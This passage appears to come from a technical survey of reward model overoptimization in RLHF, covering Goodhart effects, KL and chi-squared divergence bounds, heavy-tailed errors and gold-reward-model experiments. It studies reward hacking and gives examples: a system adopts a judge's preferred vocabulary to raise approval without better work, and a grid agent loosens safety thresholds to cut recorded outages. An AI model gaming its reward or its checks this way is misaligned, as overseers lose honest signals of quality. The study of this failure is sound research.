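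When the tuned policy stays very close to the reference policy, the correlation measured on the reference policy is enough to predict how much tuning on the proxy will differ from tuning on the true reward. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) compares the two resulting policies after scaling both rewards to the same variance. For slight tuning, the KL divergence between them is approximately (1 − ρ)/β², where ρ is the correlation and β is the strength of the KL penalty, whatever the shape of the reward distributions. The paper also proves that gentle enough tuning on a reward model improves the true reward if the model predicts the true reward better than a constant guess would.

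For stronger tuning, *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives an exact formula for the same mismatch. The formula sums the variance of the reward model's error under a series of policies, each tuned on a blend of the true reward and the proxy. In the Gaussian case this variance is the same under every policy, so measuring it on the reference policy is enough, but in general that single measurement is not sufficient. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) warn that a small average error under the reference policy does not guarantee a good tuned policy, because exponential weighting magnifies mild errors among high-scoring answers. In their mathematical model of a neural reward model, lowering β brings extra reward but also magnifies these errors, and only a limited range of β values balances the two.

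### Range restriction

A correlation can also fall because of what statisticians call range restriction, without the reward model getting any worse. For example, exam results may predict university grades well across all applicants, but much less well among the students a selective university admits, because those students' exam results are so similar.

In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.6, suppose we keep only the highest-scoring answers:

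| Answers kept | Correlation among them | Average true reward (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| Top 1% | 0.23 | 1.60 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.19 | 2.02 |

The correlation drops by two thirds, but stricter selection still yields better answers because an extra point of score corresponds to 0.6 points of true reward at every level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normally distributed errors, the correlation among the top-scoring answers eventually goes to zero, but extremely slowly.

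Range restriction also makes it hard to compare optimization methods by their correlations. With the same Gaussian reward model, exponential reweighting leaves the correlation at 0.60, while best-of-16 lowers it to about 0.38 among the answers it selects. The correlations differ only because best-of-16 produces a narrower range of scores.

A real loss of accuracy changes the slope, which is how much the average true reward rises with each extra point of score. If the average true reward rises at every level of the score, selecting by score alone cannot make the correlation negative. The −0.80 in the three-answer example therefore cannot come from range restriction. The earlier fall from 0.88 to 0.35 may partly come from it, since the standard deviation of the scores more than halved.

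The slope can also fall to zero without turning negative. In a case adapted from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score equals quality plus an independent, exponentially distributed error with a mean of 0.1. Across all answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.94. Among the top tenth of answers, which score above 1, the correlation is exactly zero and average quality is 0.90. Raising the threshold further selects only for larger errors, so average quality stays at 0.90.

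El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They show that independent errors can produce the strong version if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are common enough. For such cases they suggest keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the answers, where ρ is the correlation between score and human judgement. This is about half of the answers at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is a rough guide at best, since it gives a limit of 35% for the exponential example, where quality keeps improving until only the top 10% remain.

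### Four causes of failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the ways optimization can undermine a proxy into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects, and note that several often occur together. Gao and colleagues applied this classification to reward models, with answer length as a recurring example.

Regressional effects come from noise. If a score is the true reward plus random error, the highest-scoring answers tend to be both good and lucky. Gao and colleagues give the formula for independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of score brings, on average,

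Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. By itself, however, it only makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues observed the true reward falling in their experiments, so they concluded that some other effect was present or that the noise had a different distribution.

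Not everyone counts regressional effects as an instance of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to Garrabrant's original classification, treats them as irreducible error, which it considers outside the law's concern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) similarly reserves the word "overoptimization" for cases in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. In practice, a developer should stop optimizing when the true reward is falling, but if noise is the only problem, should continue and expect less improvement than the score indicates.

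Extremal effects occur when optimization reaches answers for which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen: a model may have learned a simplification that was accurate enough on ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may differ for unusual ones. Underspecification can cause the first, as when the length reward in the earlier example fitted the comparisons but overrated the long answer. Gao and colleagues had seen tuned models in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They expected extremal effects to be the main cause of the decline they measured in true reward. They also reasoned that collecting fresh comparisons during tuning would counter these effects but not regressional ones.

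Causal effects arise when a change raises the score without affecting what made the score informative. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Wahi describes a similar case in which a language model served as the judge. Changing a system's prompt led it to adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

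Manheim and Garrabrant hold that causal effects require intervention and that selection alone produces only regressional and extremal effects. Best-of-n is pure selection, and so is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which reweights the reference policy's existing answers. If a padded answer and an informative one have the same score, their relative frequency stays the same. Practical training changes the network's weights and can teach the policy to pad, so it may produce causal effects that best-of-n does not. Gao and colleagues did not make this distinction and expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their experiments.

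Adversarial effects require another agent with goals of its own. In the story behind the "cobra effect", colonial authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. For reward models, Gao and colleagues take this agent to be a policy that actively manipulates its score. In 2022 they judged their models too weak to do this, but warned that the regularities they had measured might not hold for models that could.

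### When quality must rise and then fall

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the possible shapes of the curve that plots true reward against optimization strength. They rank the reference policy's answers from lowest to highest score. Best-of-n depends only on this ranking, and increasing n moves probability towards its top. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how the average true reward varies along the ranking.

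They describe four possibilities, which they distinguish by whether quality is rising or falling at each end:

| Quality at the bottom of the ranking | Quality at the top of the ranking | True reward as optimization increases |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Improves throughout |
| Rising | Falling | Improves, then declines |
| Falling | Rising | Declines, then improves |
| Falling | Falling | Declines throughout |

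The three-answer example belongs in the second row. Its answers, in order of increasing score, have quality 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. Under best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.74 with no selection to 0.84 at n = 4, then declines, and is below 0.74 from n = 19 onwards.

The analysis also covers exponential reweighting and a variant that Khalaf and colleagues call best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers instead of a fixed one. When scores are evenly spread, best-of-Poisson stays within 0.007 nats of the exact KL-penalized optimum at the same average score, so an ideally tuned policy can show the same four shapes.

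Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem too broadly when they conclude that, for any bounded true reward, the curve changes direction at most once. This holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but not in general. Suppose people accept answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and answers in the top 0.1%, and reject all others. Best-of-n then returns an acceptable answer 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50, and 63% at n = 1,000. A developer who saw the decline could not be sure that it would continue.

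The condition for the bottom of the ranking also needs amending, because the start of the curve depends on all of the reference policy's output. If quality rose with score across the lowest-scoring 1% of answers and fell across the rest, the table would imply an initial improvement, but even best-of-2 would make the average answer worse. For exponential reweighting, the true reward rises at first if quality correlates positively with the score. For best-of-n, quality must instead correlate positively with the logarithm of an answer's rank, counted from the bottom.

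With that change, the true reward must rise and then fall if score and quality correlate positively across the reference policy's answers and quality declines towards the very top of the score ranking. Developers check something close to the first condition before they use a reward model, but the second concerns answers so rare that ordinary test data may contain none of them. If quality falls only among the top one in a million answers, best-of-n would need hundreds of thousands of draws per prompt before the effect became noticeable.

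Khalaf and colleagues illustrated the rise and fall with 60,000 answers that a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Under best-of-n, the true reward rose and then fell as n grew. They also tried a softer version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring candidates but doesn't always choose the highest. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, the best setting of this method gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, from around n = 50. At that setting, the covariance between true reward and score rank among the selected answers is zero, which is also the condition at the peak in the three-answer example. To find it, a developer needs true-reward ratings for a sample of answers, or ratings from a stronger judge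 as a substitute.

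## Theory: what a limit on KL divergence does and does not guarantee

Developers penalize KL divergence partly in the hope that the reward model's errors will stay small while the policy stays close to the reference policy. Whether this works depends mostly on the size of the errors on rare answers. If huge errors are as rare as in a bell curve, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average error. If they are more common, a policy can exploit them while barely diverging from the reference policy.

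### A bound on the average error

Let the error of an answer be its score minus its true reward. The bound on its average starts from the entropy inequality, named after Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any quantity f that depends on the answer:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(f)].

This follows from the solution to the tuning objective. If f is the score and β = 1, the last term is the highest value of "average score minus KL" that any policy can reach.

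Now suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with scale s under the reference policy. This means that for every number λ,

E_π₀[exp(λ(error − average error))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2).

A normal distribution with standard deviation s meets this condition exactly. Inserting f = λ(error − average error) into the entropy inequality and dividing by λ gives

rise in average error ≤ KL/λ + λs²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 KL)/s, where the bound becomes

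rise in average error ≤ s√(2 KL).

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) bounds expected rewards by the same steps. With s = 0.5 and a drift of 8 nats, the average error can rise by at most 2 points. If the average score has risen by 3 points, the average true reward must have risen by at least 1 point.

The bound covers every policy at that KL divergence, including one tuned to maximize the error, so it is often higher than the actual increase in error. In the earlier Gaussian example, with a correlation of 0.6 and a drift of 8 nats, the error has a standard deviation of 0.89. The bound allows the mean error to rise by 3.6 points, but it rises by 1.6.

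In practice, nobody knows s. If s is 0.5, an error of 2 points is four standard deviations, which a normal distribution exceeds about once in 32,000 answers. A test set of a few thousand answers is therefore too small to show much about whether the assumption holds for errors that large. Developers also usually track the KL divergence averaged over many prompts. An average of 8 nats could mean 80 nats on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and at 80 nats the bound would allow an error of 6.3 points.

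Restricting the scores to a fixed range guarantees that s is finite, but the bound may still be too loose to be useful. If scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, s can be as large as 1. In that case, once the KL divergence reaches half a nat, the bound allows the error to rise by a full point, which is the most the score could gain. OpenAI's researchers typically reached about 10 nats, far above that level.

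The same inequality also limits how much tuning can improve a policy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies it to the reward. If the reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 KL) in expected reward over the reference, whatever algorithm produced it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes a limit of the same order for the true reward when rewards are bounded. A tight limit on KL divergence therefore rules out large improvements as well as large errors.

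Wang, Liu and Blanchet object to such limits for this reason in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They drop the KL penalty and adjust the reward instead, so that the policy does nearly as well as possible under every reward function close to the learned one. In their test, a separate reward model served as the true reward, which peaked at 1.43 with their method, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 with two standard tuning algorithms.

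### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound weakens as extreme errors become more common. When the tail of the error distribution shrinks only exponentially, Mroueh's version adds a term, c × KL, where c is larger for tails that shrink more slowly. With c = 0.5, the error in the first example could rise by 6 points instead of 2.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that there is no bound for heavier tails. In the paper, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. If scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

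Their proof constructs such a policy. It takes all answers that score above t, raises their combined probability to c/t, and leaves the proportions among all other answers unchanged. This adds roughly c points or more to the average score, because answers worth at least t now appear with probability c/t. The drift is at most about

(c/t) × log(1 / original probability of exceeding t).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the drift approaches zero as t increases. Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t², and let c be 10. The drift is 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000. If scores exceeded t with probability exp(−t), the same gain would require a drift of nearly 10 nats at either threshold.

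A single overrated answer can greatly raise the average reward model score with little KL divergence. Raising the answer's probability from 0.000001 to 0.001 adds about 0.006 nats of KL divergence. If the reward model wrongly gives that answer a score of 100,000, the average score rises by about 100. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with a scale of 1, the entropy inequality limits the change in its average to 0.11. The policy behaves like the reference policy in 999 answers out of 1,000, so spot checks would probably miss the change.

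Kwa and colleagues point out that such policies are only one way to score well, and that training may not find them. In the single-answer example, with a fixed KL penalty at ordinary values of β, the optimal policy would give the overrated answer almost every time rather than once in 1,000. Its drift would be 13.8 nats, and people would quickly notice the problem. A policy that exploits the error only rarely is more likely if developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the true reward would then end up no higher than at the start, because a policy can raise its score with less drift by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

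### Light-tailed errors and the independence assumption

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty does help. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by

exp((true reward + error)/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β).

Because the two factors are independent, the second does not affect the distribution of the true reward. The policy therefore achieves the same average true reward as one tuned on the true reward at the same β, and the errors only add to the drift. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero.

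This result requires errors with tails thinner than exponential, although Kwa and colleagues state it for light-tailed errors in general. In the earlier example, where quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with mean 0.1, average quality approaches 0.90 as β falls towards 0.1. When β is 0.1 or less, the constant Z is infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice, and they show that a weaker assumption, that errors average zero at every level of true reward, is not enough even when errors are light-tailed. Suppose true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of the average receive scores with a light-tailed error that has mean zero and standard deviation 2, and all other answers receive scores equal to their true reward. The highest scores then come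 almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. As selection favors ever higher scores, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, even though much better answers exist. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but the error does not affect their conclusion.

This kind of dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. In the earlier three-answer example, which has no heavy tail, the reward model overrates the worst answer and underrates the best. Kwa and colleagues consider dependence the most likely explanation, but say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

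### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Errors are hard to measure, so they looked at the scores instead, reasoning that light-tailed scores are strong evidence of light-tailed errors. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

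The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The chatbot's texts are the more relevant test, because no developer would use a random token generator as the reference policy.

Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable under Llama that producing it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

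This is good evidence against an easy exploit in these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model with a limited text length has finitely many possible answers, so its scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The same problem can still arise if a few answers have scores large enough to outweigh their rarity.

### Chi-squared divergence

A different measure of drift gives a guarantee that does not depend on the shape of the tail. The chi-squared divergence is

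χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes making rare answers more likely far more heavily than KL divergence does. If an answer's probability rises from q to p, it contributes p log(p/q) to the KL divergence but p²/q to the chi-squared divergence. Raising an answer's probability from 0.000001 to 0.001 gives a KL divergence of 0.006 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 1.0.

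Laidlaw and colleagues use this measure to turn their definition of a proxy into a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true reward under the reference policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their reference averages. The score then splits into two parts:

score = ρ × true reward + √(1 − ρ²) × e,

where e has a variance of 1 and does not correlate with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, tuning can raise the average of e by at most √χ². Rearranging gives their lower bound:

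gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

Applied to the three-answer example, where ρ is 0.88, the bound gives the following:

| β | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.78 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 1.15 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 23.0 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

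Between the last two rows, as the bad answer becomes dominant, the KL divergence roughly triples, while the chi-squared divergence grows twentyfold and the guarantee of improvement disappears.

The guarantee needs no assumption about tails because large errors already lower the correlation. If one answer in a million has a score that is 100,000 too high, and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is about 0.01. But this correlation covers everything the reference policy could produce. A developer who estimated it from 10,000 sampled answers would have a 99% chance of missing the overrated one and might report a correlation close to 1.

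The bound also guarantees very little at the amounts of drift that developers use. In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.6, it guarantees an improvement only for KL divergences up to about 0.4 nats. At 8 nats, the chi-squared divergence is about 9 million and the bound is useless, although the true reward has risen by 2.4 standard deviations.

Best-of-n has the same problem. Mroueh shows that its chi-squared divergence can reach (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows in proportion to n rather than log n. If scores are normally distributed, this limit and the lower bound together guarantee an improvement at n = 16 only if the correlation exceeds 0.76, and at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats of KL divergence) only if it exceeds 0.9997.

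Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence itself. The resulting policy multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that increases linearly with its score, rather than exponentially, and drops answers for which the factor would be negative. As long as it drops none, the true reward rises by exactly ρ√χ² standard deviations. However, excellent but rare answers also become common much more slowly.

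One experiment compared KL and chi-squared penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Tuning without a penalty lowered the true reward from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16, while tuning with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across training runs with the KL penalty. These results also use the best strength for each penalty, which a developer would not know how to choose without observing the true reward. However, the chi-squared penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more in practice.

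In the other environments, whether the penalty applied to drift in the policy's actions or in the situations it reached mattered more than which divergence was used. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions but drove the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. With either divergence, penalizing drift in situations improved greatly on the reference policy, while penalizing drift in actions did not improve on it. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds long conversations.

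### From training error to tuned policy

Higuchi and colleagues warn that a small average error under the reference policy does not guarantee a good tuned policy, and an extreme case shows why. Suppose every answer to a prompt has a true reward and a score of 0.5, except for one terrible answer with a true reward of 0 and a score of 1. The reference policy gives the terrible answer once in a million times, so the average error is 0.000001. At β = 0.036, the optimal policy gives it about half the time. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the policy drifts only about 6 nats from the reference. A stronger penalty would prevent this failure, but for any fixed β, a rarer answer with a larger error would cause the same damage with a smaller average error.

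Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound this damage. If D is the distribution of prompts and answers on which the reward model was trained, and D′ is the one that the tuned policy produces in use, then

average error in use ≤ √(1 + χ²(D′ ‖ D)) × root-mean-square error in training.

In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.001 and the first factor is 500, so the bound is 0.5. The tuned policy's average error is also 0.5, so no tighter bound is possible from these two quantities alone.

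Tang and colleagues then show that the first factor is the product of a prompt factor, for the change in prompts, and an answer factor, for the change in answers. Suppose programming questions made up 10% of the prompts that people labelled but 50% of those in use. The prompt factor is then 1.7. If the developer also uses best-of-16 sampling, the answer factor is up to 2.9, and together they allow the training error to grow 4.8-fold. A KL penalty acts only on the answer factor. Even a policy that has not moved from the reference model can receive prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, and the remedy is to label more of those prompts.

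The training error in this bound is the gap between score and true reward. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons do not reveal this gap. The bound also counts as error any constant added to all the scores for one prompt, although such a constant is harmless. The prompt on which the policy has moved furthest determines the answer factor, so a single prompt can make the bound useless.

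Tang and colleagues also analyze a shortcut that weakens the KL penalty. To stabilize training, developers often clip the log ratio log π(y) − log π₀(y) at some threshold. With a threshold of 5, an answer that has become a million times more likely receives the same penalty as one that has become 148 times more likely. Collecting more samples does not remove this distortion, which is largest for the rare answers that the penalty is most needed to discourage. Tang and colleagues recommend raising the threshold as the number of samples grows, so that it clips only a small share of answers.

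### How much information a safe reward function needs

The discussion so far concerns policies near a reference policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what a reward function must contain to be safe without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent capable enough to find the best policy for any reward it is given.

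They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two reference points. The upper point is the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences, such as an untrained network's useless but harmless behaviour. The lower point is the value that results when a capable agent optimizes a reward unrelated to those preferences. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same researchers refine the upper point to the value of deploying no agent at all. They argue that the usual measure in theoretical work, the shortfall from the best possible policy, cannot distinguish a merely imperfect agent from a harmful one.

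Their main theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the learned reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true one. D measures how far the threshold lies above what an unrelated reward would achieve, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If the threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated reward achieves about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable in more than one environment in a billion, the learned reward must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits. A ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, so the 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT carried at most about 600,000.

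The comparison overstates the problem for a chatbot for three reasons. First, a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, whose training text also carries information about what people want. Second, the theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models generalize. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the requirement stays large if outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable in the same environments. Third, if the outcome is just the answer to a given prompt, the model can produce any answer, so p is 1 and the requirement shrinks to 2.3 bits. The theorem applies better to agents whose results depend on surroundings that nobody can specify in advance. One of the paper's examples is an agent that manages the software of an energy grid and reduces recorded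 outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result about KL limits. For any limit on how much information a reward function may contain, some reward function within that limit, combined with a tight enough KL penalty, does better than the uninformed starting policy. This requires only that some of the equally good starting policies turn out better than others. The theorem shows that such a reward function exists, but not that a reward model trained on human comparisons is one, nor how tight the penalty must be. Since a tight penalty also limits what the agent can achieve, they suggest updating the reward function while the agent acts, using people's reactions to what it does.

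## Experiments that use a large reward model in place of human judges

To find out when tuning starts to do harm, researchers have to measure the true reward at many points along the way, which quickly becomes expensive with human judges. It takes about 1,000 comparisons to estimate, to within three percentage points, how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's, so a curve of 20 points for each of ten reward models would take 200,000. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that people are also too slow to return scores while a policy is training. For these reasons, nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization had used a synthetic judge.

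The usual synthetic judge is a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores researchers define as the true reward. It labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, and it can then score the tuned policy at every KL divergence. The gold model is generally much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size is meant to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

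Best-of-n is especially cheap to study in this way. A researcher samples 60,000 answers to a prompt once, scores them with both models and sorts them by proxy score from lowest to highest. The answer at position k has the highest proxy score in a random group of n with probability

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(60,000, n),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected true reward for every n up to 60,000 from a single sample.

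### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues took their prompts and training procedure from InstructGPT. Their gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred, with no random error. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They excluded two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

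They then optimized the policy against each proxy using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled them to a variance of 1, so gains are in standard deviations. As optimization went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

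One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

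### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula with two constants, a and b, describes each curve. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score is

d (a − b d) for best-of-n,

d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

Without b, the gain would grow in proportion to √KL, as it does in the Gaussian case. b measures how strongly the curve bends away from that line. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal effects, and the difference between a and the steeper slope of the proxy score to the regressional effect.

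The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement learning law more by trial and error. This law cannot hold for very small drifts, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite, but the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed a third constant.

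Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so

d = a / 2b, with a gain of a² / 4b.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so

d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b exp(a/b − 1).

The following table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n and a = 0.5 and b = 0.15 for reinforcement learning:

| KL (nats) | n needed | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
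|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.91 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.29 |
| 106 | – | – | 1.55 (peak) |
| 400 | – | – | 1.01 |

With these constants, best-of-n does little damage at any practical n. Its gain peaks at n = 1,400, is only 7% lower at n = 60,000, and would reach zero at 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning has no similar practical limit, because further training steps keep adding drift.

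The peak for reinforcement learning is also sensitive to b. Lowering b by 10%, from 0.15 to 0.135, moves the peak from 106 to 223 nats and raises the gain there from 1.55 to 2.02. A developer who estimated the constants from the early part of a run could therefore misjudge the best stopping point by a factor of two.

### Larger proxies, more comparisons, larger policies

When Gao and colleagues held the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed, larger proxies overoptimized less. The constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, which let them predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same *a* for every proxy and let only *b* fall as the proxies grew, which they interpret as a smooth improvement in robustness.

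More comparisons helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size barely beat chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, but training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. The researchers were surprised that larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier, and mentioned that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this finding. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on test comparisons hold up equally well under optimization, whether that loss is due to size or data.

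The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. This comparison covers only two policies, neither of which is large by today's standards.

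### The KL penalty, and KL as a yardstick

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop drifting earlier but didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it worked like early stopping. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO itself also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, so even the runs without a penalty had some restraint.

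Early stopping can still be valuable if it ends training before the gold score falls from its peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a KL penalty and averaged two gold models to measure the true reward. The gold score levelled off instead of falling sharply. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no counterpart in the gold score, yet the gold score was at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In single runs with other penalties, it fell by 0.067 under a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 under stronger ones. Two judges from another model family preferred the tuned policy's answers to the starting policy's about two thirds of the time in the only pairing for which the paper reports this figure. With a moderate penalty, the proxy score greatly exaggerated the policy's improvement,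 but the policy kept most of the improvement it had made.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. In their experiments, both improving the policy and overoptimizing it took far more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n.

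### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimization still occurs with DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons and seven values of β, the strength of the KL constraint. They used GPT-4 in place of the gold model to judge how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

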